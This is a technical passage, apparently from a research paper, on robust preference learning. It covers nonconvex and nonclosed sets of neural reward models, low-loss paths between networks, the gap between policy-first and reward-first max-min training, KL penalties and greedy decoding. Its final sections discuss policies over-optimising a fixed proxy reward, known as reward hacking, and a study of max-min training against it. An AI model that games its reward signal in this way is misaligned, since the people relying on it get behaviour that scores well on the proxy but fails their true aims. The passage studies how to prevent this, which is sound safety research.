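Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2020) prove in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* that the set of functions a standard feedforward network can represent, with its layers and units fixed and its weights unrestricted, can be convex only if the activation function is a polynomial. The result assumes at least one hidden layer, inputs that range over a region with non-empty interior, and an activation that is locally Lipschitz (its slope is bounded on every bounded interval). ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, softplus and the other common activations are locally Lipschitz but not polynomial, so none of them gives a convex set.

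The proof works by counting linearly independent functions. Call a function in the class a centre if the straight line from it to every other member stays inside the class. Petersen and colleagues show that the class has at most as many linearly independent centres as the network has parameters. In a convex class every member is a centre, so a convex class would have to sit inside a linear model with at most as many fixed features as the network has parameters, much like the linear rewards of Zhu and colleagues. But shifting the input of a network with a non-polynomial activation yields infinitely many linearly independent functions, so the class cannot be convex.

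With polynomial activations, the set can be convex or nonconvex. For a network with one input and one hidden layer of N units whose activation is x^m, the set is convex exactly when N is at least m.

Petersen and colleagues show that, for activations including ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, a weighted average of networks can be arbitrarily far from every network of the same size. If an average is at distance 0.01 from the class, multiplying the networks' outputs by 1,000 increases that distance to 10. The scaled networks are still in the class because the multiplication can be absorbed into their last layers. This argument requires unlimited weights. A cap on the weights also bounds the scores, so the distance can't grow indefinitely.

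These theorems cover every function the architecture can compute. The version space keeps only those that fit the data, so it may be convex even when the full class is not. The nonconvexity does carry over if the threshold is loose enough to admit, with some room to spare, the constant reward, which scores every response equally. If two functions in the class have an average outside it, we can shrink both towards zero until they are plausible. Their average is still outside the class, because otherwise we could scale it back up to recover the original average. A threshold that loose is of little use, though, since the constant reward gives even odds on every comparison. With a tighter threshold, whether the version space is convex depends on the data and the architecture. The ReLU example, where the constant reward did not qualify, shows that averages can be missing there as well.

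### When no reward model is the worst

Closedness matters as well as convexity. A set of functions is closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. If the version space is not closed, a policy may have no worst-case reward model, only a sequence of reward models whose payoffs approach the infimum.

Suppose a reward model has one weight w and scores a response with feature x at σ(wx). Three responses have features −1, 0 and 1. The response with feature 0 is the baseline and always scores 1/2. Someone has preferred the response with feature 1 to the one with feature −1. Increasing w always improves the fit, because the score difference σ(w) − σ(−w) rises towards 1 without reaching it. A policy that always gives the response with feature −1 has payoff σ(−w) − 1/2, which is −0.4933 at w = 5 and −0.49995 at w = 10. The payoff approaches −1/2 as w grows, but no w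 attains it. If we cap w at 10, w = 10 gives both the best fit and the worst case for this policy.

Whether a set of networks is closed depends on how one measures the distance between functions. Petersen and colleagues consider two kinds of norm:

- In the L^p norms with finite p, which average the difference over inputs, no activation in practical use gives a closed set. With ReLU, for example, ReLU(nx + 1) − ReLU(nx) is 0 below −1/n, 1 above 0, and a ramp in between. As n grows the ramp steepens into a jump, which no continuous network can compute.
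- In the uniform norm, which takes the largest difference at any input, the ramps do not converge to the jump. ReLU networks with one hidden layer are closed in this norm, but sigmoid, tanh and softplus networks are not.

Petersen and colleagues conjectured that deeper ReLU networks are closed in the uniform norm too. Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, disproved this using networks with two hidden layers of four and six units. The limit in their construction is a larger ReLU network. According to Mahan, King and Cloninger (2020), in *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces*, requiring derivatives to converge as well doesn't generally make the sets closed when activations are smooth. In a sequence they analyse, each halving of the error requires roughly doubling the size of the weights.

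Bounding the weights fixes these problems. For any continuous activation and a compact set of inputs, Petersen and colleagues prove that the networks whose weights and biases stay below a fixed cap form a compact set of functions, in both the uniform norm and the L^p norms. The functions that meet the likelihood threshold are then a closed subset of a compact set, so every policy has a worst-case reward. The cap is a fairly natural assumption. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that AdamW, the standard optimiser for large networks, can converge only to weights no larger than 1/λ, where λ is the strength of its weight decay. But a cap does not make the version space convex, since the ReLU example was nonconvex with its weights capped at 1.

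Missing limits also affect the game less than missing averages do. If two reward models differ by at most δ on every response, any policy's payoffs under the two are within 2δ of each other. Adding all the uniform limits to a version space therefore changes neither the policy-first nor the reward-first value, whereas adding averages can lower the reward-first value. But without the limits, there may be no saddle point, and a search for the worst reward model may keep increasing the weights.

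The best fit that defines the threshold may not exist either. *Does a sparse ReLU network training problem always admit an optimum?* (2023) notes that the usual classification loss has no optimum on a single training pair, whatever the architecture. The Bradley–Terry loss also has no optimum when some network ranks every training comparison correctly, because scaling up that network's scores brings the loss ever closer to zero without reaching it. The threshold must then refer to the highest likelihood that the networks can approach. Capping the weights also ensures that a best fit exists.

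### Low-loss paths

Many experiments test whether a path of low loss connects two separately trained networks. Such a path stays within the set of weights whose loss is below some threshold, and a version space defined over weights is a set of this kind.

The early evidence was weaker than it seemed. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, found that a bug had restricted one well-known method to networks that were already close together. When they ran another method four times, the highest training loss along its path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, compared with about 0.01 for a trained network and about 2.3 for an untrained one. Their own method moves the weights one layer at a time and retrains after each step. It kept the loss at or below 0.006 on a standard image classifier and worked across many other image architectures.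 Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, have since found low-loss paths for an image generator and for a model that matches images with text. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) reports finding them in all ten repeats on a small arithmetic task and conjectures that the low-loss region is a single connected piece.

For language models, the best evidence comes from Zhang, Kim and colleagues, who trained small GPT-2 models of about 30 million parameters. After they matched equivalent units, validation loss still rose by 0.18 to 0.45 along the straight line between two models, depending on the dataset and optimiser. Along a path with one bend, it rose by only 0.01 to 0.06. They also prove that in wide enough two-layer ReLU networks, the solutions a given optimiser favours form a connected set. For a network with only two hidden units, they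 construct a case where every path between certain solutions passes through a substantial loss.

Reward models seem easier to connect, because developers usually fine-tune them from one pretrained model. Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned reward models this way for summarisation and found that accuracy along the straight line between two of them was at least as high as the value interpolated from the accuracies at the ends. They say this fails for networks trained from scratch. Shared pretraining isn't always enough. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, as summarised in *speculative inferences about path dependence in llm*, found that straight lines between fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT often pass through regions of high loss, unlike those between copies of RoBERTa, which was pretrained for much longer. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports that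 the barrier between fine-tuned language models grows with training time, although it stayed below 0.35 under a method that limits how far the weights can move.

We can infer little from this about averages of functions. A path can show that plausible reward models are connected, but the earlier example of two curves showed that connectedness doesn't guarantee convexity. The absence of a path also proves little, because the plausible weights in the product example form two separate pieces, yet the set of functions is still convex. Even a straight line averages weights rather than scores, and the two averages differed in the ReLU example.

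Under some conditions, averaging the weights of several networks gives roughly the average of their scores. *Rewarded soups* (2023) derives this approximation for two weight vectors that are close together. *Merge and Guide* (2025) finds that merging the weights of several value models, which predict reward during text generation, works about as well as averaging their predictions, though averaging the predictions is slightly better in one case. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) finds that in very wide image classifiers with L layers, averaging the weights of two networks gives outputs roughly proportional to their average output, but smaller by a factor of 2^(L−1). Shrinking all the outputs doesn't change which class has the highest score, but it would matter for a reward model. With three layers, a score difference of 4 would become 1, and the predicted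 preference would drop from 98 to 73 per cent unless the last layer were scaled back up.

Ramé and colleagues tested the approximation directly on reward models. Averaged weights and averaged scores had similar accuracy on new comparisons, but when the researchers swapped 25 per cent of the training labels, the averaged weights reproduced fewer of the wrong labels. In their simplified model, a feature that a training run learns with probability p counts in proportion to p in the averaged scores and to p² in the averaged weights, so a feature that half the runs learn would count for 0.5 and 0.25 respectively.

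Networks with low loss can also compute very different functions. In work included in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Yunis and colleagues found a convex region of low loss in weight space whose corners were all accurate networks but shared few correct predictions. Accuracy on test comparisons is therefore a weak check on whether one reward model reproduces the average of two others. Showing that the network with averaged weights doesn't compute the averaged scores isn't decisive either, since another network of the same size might.

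## How large can the gap between the two values be?

The gap depends on the highest payoff any policy can earn under a given reward model. It equals the lowest such payoff among the plausible models minus the lowest among their averages. A version space can therefore lack many averages of its members and still have no gap, as long as none of the missing averages limits policies to a lower payoff than every plausible model does.

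### A formula for the gap

Write B(r) for the payoff of the best policy under a reward function r:

B(r) = max over π of V(π, r).

The reward-first value is the minimum of B over the version space R. The policy-first value is the minimum of B over the *convex hull* of R, which consists of R and all weighted averages of its members.

First, add the averages. Let r̄ = t₁r₁ + … + tₖrₖ be an average of plausible reward models. For a fixed policy the payoff is linear in the reward, so

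V(π, r̄) = t₁V(π, r₁) + … + tₖV(π, rₖ).

A weighted average is never below its smallest term, so some rᵢ is at least as bad for π as r̄. A reward player who moves second therefore gains nothing from the averages, and the policy-first value stays the same. This also holds with a KL penalty.

Second, exchange the order of play. The hull supplies the convexity that the reward side lacked. With finitely many prompts and responses, Sion's theorem therefore applies to the enlarged game:

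policy-first value = min over the hull of R of B(r).

Subtracting this from the reward-first value gives

order gap = [min over R of B(r)] − [min over the hull of R of B(r)].

Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), go through the same steps for uncertain transition probabilities, where the argument requires the uncertainty to be independent from one state to the next. Uncertain rewards don't need this restriction because a policy's return is linear in the rewards. Gidel and colleagues also use convex hulls, in games where both players choose neural networks. They prove that the two orders of play give the same value once each player can use averages from its own class.

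If both minima exist, as they do when the weights are capped, the gap is zero exactly when some minimiser of B over the hull belongs to R. This is why adding one function closed the gap in the first two-response example, even though the enlarged class was still not convex. The curve that bulged away from the origin had a gap because the minimiser over the hull is the midpoint of the curve's two ends, which is not in R.

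Without a KL penalty, a gap also requires that no single policy be best under every reward model in the minimising average r̄. If one policy were best under all of them, its payoff under r̄ would be the weighted average of the values B(rᵢ). At least one B(rᵢ) would then be no higher than B(r̄), and the gap would be zero. Plausible reward models can therefore give very different scores without creating a gap, as long as the same response to each prompt is best under all of them.

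There is also no gap, even if the set of plausible reward functions is nonconvex, when the reward player can choose each response's score independently and the baseline always scores 0. The lowest plausible scores then together form a plausible reward function, which is the worst one for every policy. Grand-Clément proves the corresponding result for transition probabilities. With a neural network, the reward player can't choose the scores independently, because the same weights produce all of them.

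### An example with two features

Let each response have two features, x = (x₁, x₂), and let the reward model be

r(x) = |w₁x₁ + w₂x₂|,

with each weight between −4 and 4. This is a network with two ReLU units, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z).

The data come from two old prompts. On one, people compared a response with features (1, 1) to a response with features (0, 0), and on the other they compared (1, −1) to (0, 0). The response (0, 0) lost all five comparisons on each prompt. It scores 0 whatever the weights are, so the average loss over the ten comparisons is

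½ ln(1 + e^(−a)) + ½ ln(1 + e^(−b)), where a = |w₁ + w₂| and b = |w₁ − w₂|.

A reward model is plausible if its average loss is at most ln(1 + e^(−1)), or 0.313. The best fit puts a weight of 4 on one feature and 0 on the other, which gives an average loss of 0.018. Over ten comparisons, a plausible reward model's total loss can therefore exceed the best fit's by at most about 2.95, so it makes the data at least 5 per cent as probable as the best fit does.

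A new prompt has two possible responses, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and the baseline is (0, 0). Only this prompt counts towards the payoff. A scores |w₁| and B scores |w₂|.

| Reward function | Score of (1, 1) | Score of (1, −1) | Score of A | Score of B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.313 |
| w = (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.313 |
| Average of these two functions | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.313 |
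| w = (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.503 |

**The reward-first value is 1.** The best policy always gives the higher-scoring response, so it earns the larger of |w₁| and |w₂|. This equals (a + b)/2, because the larger of a and b is |w₁| + |w₂| and the smaller is the difference between |w₁| and |w₂|. The loss ln(1 + e^(−z)) is convex in z, so its value at (a + b)/2 is no higher than the average loss, which is at most ln(1 + e^(−1)). Since the loss falls as z rises, (a + b)/2 must be at least 1. The weights (1, 0) are plausible and give exactly 1.

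**The policy-first value is 1/2.** As in the first two-response example, no policy can guarantee more than 1/2 against both (1, 0) and (0, 1). The even mix guarantees 1/2 because it earns (|w₁| + |w₂|)/2, and at least one of |w₁| and |w₂| is at least 1.

The order gap is therefore 1/2. The third row of the table shows the minimiser over the hull, which is the averaged reward (|x₁| + |x₂|)/2. It fits the data exactly as well as the two reward models it averages, and it gives every policy a payoff of 1/2. No network in the class computes it, because scoring A and B at 1/2 would require both weights to have absolute value 1/2, and then either (1, 1) or (1, −1) would score 0 instead of 1. Computing the average takes four ReLU units.

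Every plausible reward model scores A and B differently, although the data contain no evidence for ranking either one higher. If the two weights have the same size, one of the old winning responses scores 0, and the average loss is at least half of ln 2, or 0.347, however well the model fits the other five comparisons.

A tighter threshold widens the gap here. If the highest permitted average loss is ln(1 + e^(−c)), for some c between 0 and 4, the same proof gives values of c and c/2, so the gap is c/2. With no slack, only the best fits remain and the gap is 2. More data of the same kind also widens the gap. With fifty unanimous comparisons on each prompt instead of five, and the same total slack of 2.95, c rises to about 3.02 and the gap to 1.51. Comparisons of A with B would be more useful. If they ruled out every reward model that ranks B first, "always A" would be the best policy under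 all the remaining models, and the gap would disappear.

The gap can also be interpreted as the value of information. Grand-Clément considers a repeated choice between two actions whose rewards are either (1, 0) in every period or (0, 1) in every period. A policy that never observes its rewards can guarantee only 1/2 per period. A policy that observes the first reward can choose the better action from then on and receive 1 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 5 and 9.5, compared with 10 when the rewards are known from the start. In the reward-first order, the policy player knows the rewards from the start. In offline training, the policy never receives the true reward, so it cannot learn which action is better by observing rewards.

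With more responses, the gap can cover almost the whole range of scores. Suppose a prompt has n responses and there are n plausible reward models, each of which scores a different response at 1 and the rest at 0. The policy-first value is 1/n, from choosing uniformly at random, and the reward-first value is 1. For n = 1,000, the gap is 0.999. If no score is below the baseline's, the reward-first value for a single prompt is at most n times the policy-first value, since a uniform policy gets at least 1/n of the highest score. The two-feature example reaches this limit with n = 2, but a language model has so many possible responses that the limit rules out very little.

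### What a KL penalty changes

With a KL penalty of weight β, the payoff of the best policy has a closed form. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, derive it for language models trained under safety constraints. For one prompt, and with a baseline worth 0, it is

B(r) = β ln E[e^(r/β)],

where E is the average over responses from the reference policy. The policy that achieves it multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. As β shrinks to zero, B approaches the highest score, and as β grows, it approaches the average score under the reference policy. The gap formula still holds with this B.

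In the two-feature example, let the reference policy give A and B equal probability. The policy-first value is still 1/2, because the even mix is now the reference policy and has no penalty. In the reward-first order, B rises with both scores. One score is at least 1 and the other at least 0, so the reward player can do no better than the weights (1, 0) or (0, 1). The reward-first value is therefore

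β ln((1 + e^(1/β))/2).

This is 0.931 at β = 0.1 and 0.620 at β = 1. For large β it is about 1/2 + 1/(8β).

The gap narrows because the penalty flattens B. Huang and colleagues show that the curvature of B in any direction of reward change is the variance of that change under the current best policy, divided by β. Moving from (1, 0) to (0, 1) raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount, so at the midpoint, where the policy is an even mix, the variance is 1 and the curvature is 1/β. Each end of this line is half a unit from the midpoint, so for large β, B is higher at the ends than at the midpoint by about ½ × (½)² × 1/β, or 1/(8β). For small β, nearly all the curvature is close to the midpoint, and B approaches the sharp corner it has without a penalty.

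B still has some curvature at every finite β unless the two reward functions differ only by a constant. Under the even reference policy, B's minimum over the hull is always at the averaged reward. No network in the class computes that reward, so the gap stays positive.

This changes if the reference policy is lopsided, for example if it gives A with probability 0.9. The reward player now does better by putting the reward on B, which the reference policy rarely gives. If β is at least 1/ln 9, or about 0.455, the best policy under (0, 1) still gives A at least half the time. For such a policy, (0, 1) is also the worst plausible reward, so the two form a saddle point.

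| β | Reward-first value, even reference | Gap, even reference | Gap, reference gives A with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.931 | 0.431 | 0.321 |
| 0.5 | 0.717 | 0.217 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.120 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.512 | 0.012 | 0 |

A penalty can close the gap completely if it moves the minimiser over the hull onto a plausible reward model. In this example, a penalty with an even reference policy never closes the gap completely.

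Only the size of β relative to the scores matters, because multiplying β and all the scores by 10 multiplies both values by 10. Huang and colleagues trained their models with β at 0.1 or 0.025, but we can infer little about the gap from those numbers without knowing the scale of the scores. For a uniform reference policy over n responses, an exercise in Grand-Clément's notes implies that the penalty can lower either value by at most β ln n. With two responses and β = 0.1, this limit is 0.069, almost exactly the amount by which the penalty lowers the reward-first value in the table. The penalty can have a much larger effect when there are many responses. In the example with 1,000 responses, β = 0.1 reduces the gap from 0.999 to 0.313, because the policy is penalized for concentrating on a response that the reference policy gives only once in a thousand times.

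Huang and colleagues also discuss MaxMin-RLHF, a method that trains a policy to raise the lowest of several rewards, each representing a different group of people. They wrongly assume that the least favourable mixture of these rewards is always a single reward, which could be found by computing B for each. If so, no finite set of reward models would have a gap. But for the rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1) with an even reference policy, the least favourable mixture gives each reward a weight of one half at every β. In the lopsided case, the least favourable mixture is a single reward when β is at least 0.455.

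For a finite list of reward models, a developer can estimate the gap without training a policy. The developer samples responses from the reference policy, scores them with every reward model, and minimises B first over the list and then over weighted averages of its members. The second problem is convex and has one weight per reward model. Huang and colleagues use a similar calculation to choose the weight of a safety score, and illustrate it with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. For models trained at eight different weights, six of the safety improvements predicted by the formula fell within the confidence intervals of the measured values and two fell slightly below.

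This supports using the formula for trained language models, at least for one pair of scores and models with about 7 billion parameters. The estimate is less reliable when β is small, because a few rare, high-scoring responses dominate the average of e^(r/β), and a sample of 128 may miss them. The estimate also covers only the list, and the gap for the whole version space may be larger or smaller because adding reward models can lower either minimum.

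### A bound from approximation

Finding the exact gap requires two minimisations, one of them over all the networks in the version space. A single plausible reward model close to the least favourable averaged reward r̄, the minimiser of B over the hull, is enough to bound it.

Take any r in R and let d = r − r̄ be the difference in scores. For every policy π,

V(π, r) = V(π, r̄) + (average of d under π) − (average of d under the baseline).

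The best policy under r therefore earns at most B(r̄) plus the largest possible value of the last two terms. Since B(r̄) is the policy-first value and the reward-first value is at most B(r),

order gap ≤ average over prompts of [highest d on any response − average d under the baseline].

If r is within δ of r̄ on every response, the gap is at most 2δ. One δ comes from overscoring the policy's response and the other from underscoring the baseline. If every reward model scores the baseline at 0, the second error disappears and the gap is at most δ. The two-feature example attains this bound. Every plausible reward model scores A or B at 1 or more, while r̄ scores both at 1/2, so the smallest possible δ is 1/2, which equals the gap. The bound also holds with a KL penalty.

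Errors that are the same for every response to a prompt cancel, so r only has to match r̄ up to a constant for each prompt. Suppose we measure policies in the two-feature example against an even mix of A and B instead of (0, 0), with no KL penalty. The policy-first value is then 0. The reward player can choose weights of about (4, 3.86), which give both responses scores far above 1/2 that differ by only 0.14. This reward model just meets the likelihood threshold. The best policy under it beats the even mix by 0.07, so the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.07. A baseline can also increase the gap, as in the earlier ReLU example, where an even-mix baseline created a gap of 1/4.

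With a KL penalty there is a second bound, which shrinks with the square of the approximation error. Let π̄ be the best policy under r̄, and suppose r is one of the plausible reward models that make up the average r̄. The policy π̄ and the reward r̄ form a saddle point of the enlarged game, so no reward model in the average gives π̄ less than r̄ does. Their weighted average payoff equals the payoff under r̄, so they must all give π̄ exactly that payoff. Switching from r̄ to r therefore gains the policy player nothing unless the policy changes too, and the penalty limits what it gains by changing. If s is the difference between the highest and lowest d on a prompt, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, gives

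order gap ≤ (average of s² over prompts) / (8β).

In the two-feature example with the even reference policy, s is 1 and the bound is 1/(8β). At β = 1 the bound is 0.125, close to the true gap of 0.120. At β = 0.1 it is 1.25, so the first bound, 0.5, is tighter.

Work on other nonconvex optimisation problems uses a similar measure. *Asymptotically Strong Dual of Smooth Nonconvex Problems* (2026) relates the gap between a problem and its dual to the Hausdorff distance between a set and its convex hull, which is the greatest distance from any point of the hull to the nearest point of the set. *Why Is the European Electricity Auction Often in Equilibrium?* (2025) uses the same distance to extend its analysis to nonzero gaps. For reward models this distance can be far too pessimistic, because it depends on the average that the version space approximates worst, while the order gap depends only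 on how well the version space approximates r̄. If r̄ is plausible, the gap is zero even if the version space approximates other averages badly.

r̄ is unknown until someone solves the enlarged game, and the architecture alone doesn't determine δ. Petersen and colleagues' result on averages rules out any general bound when the weights are unlimited, and with capped weights the bound may be no smaller than the range of the scores. Getting a useful value of δ requires constructing a plausible reward model that is close to r̄ on the responses a policy might give, including those nobody has compared.

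## What does a policy lose when the reward model is fixed first?

The order gap is a difference between two values, but a developer ends up with a policy. Choosing the policy first gives it a performance guarantee under the true reward, and the proof doesn't require convexity, so it applies directly to neural reward models. Fixing the reward model first loses this guarantee, and the policy can then do far worse than a safe alternative that the data covered well.

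### The policy-first guarantee

Write W(π) for the lowest payoff of a policy π over the version space R:

W(π) = min over r in R of V(π, r).

Let π̂ be the policy with the highest W, which is the policy-first choice. Let r* be the true reward, and suppose it is in R. Pick any comparison policy π_c, such as the best policy under r* or a cautious policy that the data cover well. Then π̂ falls short of π_c by at most the uncertainty about π_c's own payoff:

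1. The shortfall is V(π_c, r*) − V(π̂, r*). Both terms subtract the same baseline, so this is a difference in true average score.
2. Since r* is in R, π̂ earns at least W(π̂) under it. The shortfall is therefore at most V(π_c, r*) − W(π̂).
3. Since no policy has a higher W than π̂, W(π̂) ≥ W(π_c). The shortfall is therefore at most V(π_c, r*) − W(π_c).
4. Let r_c be a worst-case reward for π_c. The shortfall is then at most V(π_c, r*) − V(π_c, r_c).

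Only step 3 uses the max-min optimality of π̂, so if training finds a policy whose W is within ε of the highest, the bound grows by ε.

The final bound involves only the policy π_c. If the data determine π_c's lead over the baseline to within 0.1, π̂ falls short of π_c by at most 0.1, even if the data contain nothing about most other responses.

Zhan and colleagues, whose proof follows these steps, also work out how fast the bound shrinks with more data. They define a coverage coefficient C as the largest ratio, over reward models in the class, between two errors. One is the error in π_c's lead over the baseline, counted only when the reward model understates that lead. The other is the typical (root-mean-square) error in score differences on the kind of pairs that people compared. With N comparisons, the shortfall is with high probability at most a constant times

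C κ √(log(effective number of preference models in the class) / N),

where the constant depends slightly on how high the probability has to be. Four times as many comparisons therefore roughly halve the bound. The factor κ is large when scores can differ so much that choices become nearly certain, because such choices reveal little about the exact difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model it is about 5 if scores range from 0 to 1, and about 57 if they range from 0 to 4.

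Suppose one response in each comparison comes from the baseline. Then C is at most the square root of the largest ratio between a response's probability under π_c and its probability under the source of the other response. If that ratio is 9, C is at most 3. Zhan and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that no method can avoid this dependence on coverage in general. Liu, Lu and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a game that penalises poor likelihood instead of imposing a threshold.

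### What a pre-selected reward can't guarantee

Now suppose a developer fixes a reward model r_f and trains the policy π_f that does best under it. Step 3 would need W(π_f) ≥ W(π_c), but all we know is that π_f does at least as well as π_c under r_f. The shortfall of π_f splits into three parts:

[V(π_c, r*) − V(π_c, r_f)] + [V(π_c, r_f) − V(π_f, r_f)] + [V(π_f, r_f) − V(π_f, r*)].

The first part is the error in r_f's estimate of π_c's reward, which good coverage of π_c keeps small. The middle part is never positive, because π_f is best under r_f. The last part is the amount by which r_f overrates π_f, and good coverage of π_c does not limit it. Training tends to make this amount large because it picks the policy that r_f rates highest.

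*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* makes the same criticism of ordinary RLHF and of direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Both methods treat one fitted reward as exact, so they favour an action with a slightly higher fitted reward even when that reward is much less certain than the alternative's.

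In the reward-first order, r_f is chosen more carefully than in ordinary fitting, but the problem remains. The policy π_f earns the reward-first value under r_f, while its worst-case payoff, like any policy's, is at most the policy-first value. So π_f's payoff under r_f overstates its worst-case payoff by at least the order gap.

Even when the gap is zero, a policy that is optimal for the fixed reward model can still lack the worst-case guarantee. Adding the average (1/2, 1/2) to the first two-response example closed the gap. The reward-first order then selects that average, under which every policy earns 1/2. "Always A" is therefore among the optimal policies, but its worst-case payoff is 0.

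A KL penalty removes such ties because each reward model then has only one best policy. If the two values are equal, the policy chosen when the policy moves first is best under r_f, so it must be π_f. Step 3 then also holds for π_f, with the penalty subtracted from all payoffs.

### A safe response that the policy abandons

Suppose a prompt has responses A, B and S, plus a baseline response worth 0. The class contains two reward functions. One scores (A, B, S) as (1, 0, 0.6), and the other scores them as (0, 1, 0.6). People compared S with the baseline 1,000 times and preferred S 646 times, as a reward difference of 0.6 predicts. They compared A with B twice and preferred each once. Both functions fit these data equally well.

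| Policy | Payoff if (1, 0, 0.6) is true | Payoff if (0, 1, 0.6) is true | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always S | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A or B with equal chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the policy-first order, the best policy always gives S, which guarantees 0.6. In the reward-first order, for each function, some policy earns 1, so the value is 1 and the policy always gives A or always gives B. If the other function is the true one, that policy earns 0.

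The data left no doubt about S, so under the policy-first guarantee π̂ can't fall short of "always S". The reward-first policy can fall short of it by 0.6. A reward-first developer would have chosen S under the averaged reward, (0.5, 0.5, 0.6), but the class doesn't contain that reward.

A KL penalty reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. Suppose the reference policy gives each response a third of the time. With β = 0.1, the reward-first policy trained on (1, 0, 0.6) gives A 98 per cent of the time and earns only 0.01, before the penalty, if the other function is true. The policy-first choice earns 0.56 under either function. With β = 1, the reward-first policy earns 0.38 if the other function is true, and the policy-first choice earns 0.54 under either.

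### What it would be worth to know the reward

The order gap is a worst-case measure of the value of information. It is how much more one could guarantee by learning the true reward before choosing a policy, which is 0.4 in the three-response example.

Under its own worst-case plausible reward, any policy earns at most the policy-first value, while the best policy for that reward earns at least the reward-first value. If that reward is the true one, knowing it beforehand would therefore have added at least the gap between the two values.

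The converse fails. Suppose every weighted average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is a plausible reward. The gap is then zero, yet a developer who uses the even mix would still gain 1/2 by learning that the reward is (1, 0). Learning the reward doesn't raise the guarantee, because the reward might instead be (1/2, 1/2), and knowing that wouldn't help.

As in the two-feature example, more comparisons remove the gap once one policy is best under every remaining reward model. In the three-response example, comparing S with the baseline more times doesn't help, because both reward functions make the same prediction. But each vote for A over B lowers the log-likelihood of (0, 1, 0.6) by 1 relative to (1, 0, 0.6), so with a slack of 2, a three-vote lead for A rules out (0, 1, 0.6) and makes "always A" the best policy in both orders. If (1, 0, 0.6) is true, A's lead grows by about 0.46 votes per comparison,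 so a three-vote lead should take six or seven comparisons. Comparing A with S would also work, but should take about 16 to 18.

### Greedy decoding

The policy-first guarantee can depend on the policy randomising, but some deployed language models don't randomise. Under *greedy decoding*, the model outputs the most probable token at every step, so it always gives the same response to the same prompt.

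In the two-feature example, where A scores |w₁| and B scores |w₂|, the even mix guaranteed 1/2. A greedy model must choose one response. "Always A" scores 0 if the weights are (0, 1), and "always B" scores 0 if they are (1, 0), so the guarantee falls to 0. The reward-first value stays at 1, because the best policy for a known reward doesn't need to randomise. Greedy decoding therefore doubles the gap between the reward-first value and the guarantee, from 1/2 to 1.

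A policy that gives A with probability 0.51 has a worst-case payoff of 0.49 when it samples and 0 when it decodes greedily. The training objective doesn't reflect this drop because the switch to greedy decoding happens after training.

The loss can be smaller over many prompts because the guarantee is for average payoff. Suppose two equally common prompts both offer a choice between A and B with these features. A policy that always gives A to one prompt and B to the other earns (|w₁| + |w₂|)/2, the same as the even mix, so it guarantees 1/2 without randomising. But greedy decoding of a trained even mix would produce this split only by luck. Greedy decoding does no harm in the three-response example, since the best policy there always gives S.

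### Training against correlated proxies

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) trained policies in the policy-first order and measured both their worst-case and true returns. They define plausibility by correlation instead of likelihood. A reward function is plausible if, over the situations and actions that the developer's reference policy produces, it has a given correlation ρ with the developer's proxy reward and a fixed mean and variance.

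This set isn't convex, because the average of two different functions with the same variance has a lower variance. Geometrically it is the surface of a sphere, and the averages fill the inside. That does no harm in the policy-first order, because a fixed policy's payoff is linear in the reward and reaches its minimum on the surface. With the mean set to 0 and the variance to 1, the worst-case return has a closed form:

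ρ E[proxy] − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − E[proxy]²).

Here E[proxy] is the policy's average standardised proxy reward, and χ² measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy's. A policy that departs from the reference behaviour without raising its proxy reward incurs the full penalty.

The study used five environments: traffic control, pandemic response, blood glucose control, a small tomato-watering grid world, and RLHF. In the RLHF environment, a language model with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy reward and one with 8 billion supplied the "true" reward. The main comparison method was ORPO (occupancy-regularised policy optimisation), which maximises the single given proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Returns are standardised so that the reference policy scores 0.

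| Environment | Worst case, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | True return, max-min | True return, ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −268 | −19,600 | 12.7 | 16.9 |
| Pandemic | −63 | −5,310,000 | 1.25 | −1.04 |
| Glucose | −1.71 | −27.5 | 6,300 | 6,000 |
| Tomato | −1.37 | −1.51 | 4.56 | 6.28 |
| RLHF | −0.10 | −1.84 | 5.38 | 8.30 |

Max-min training had the better worst case in all five environments, as expected, since it optimises the worst case. ORPO had the higher true return in three of them. In the pandemic environment, though, ORPO's policy had a lower true return than the reference policy, which is the failure that max-min training should prevent.

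Some of the improvement came from better estimation. Both methods use a second network to estimate how much more often the new policy takes an action than the reference policy does. When Liu and colleagues trained that network more thoroughly for ORPO, its worst-case return improved to −8.79 in the glucose environment and to −1.09 in the tomato environment, where it beat max-min. In the RLHF environment, they also trained a policy with a group of reward models. Its worst-case return was lower than max-min's, and its true return was only a little higher than the reference policy's.

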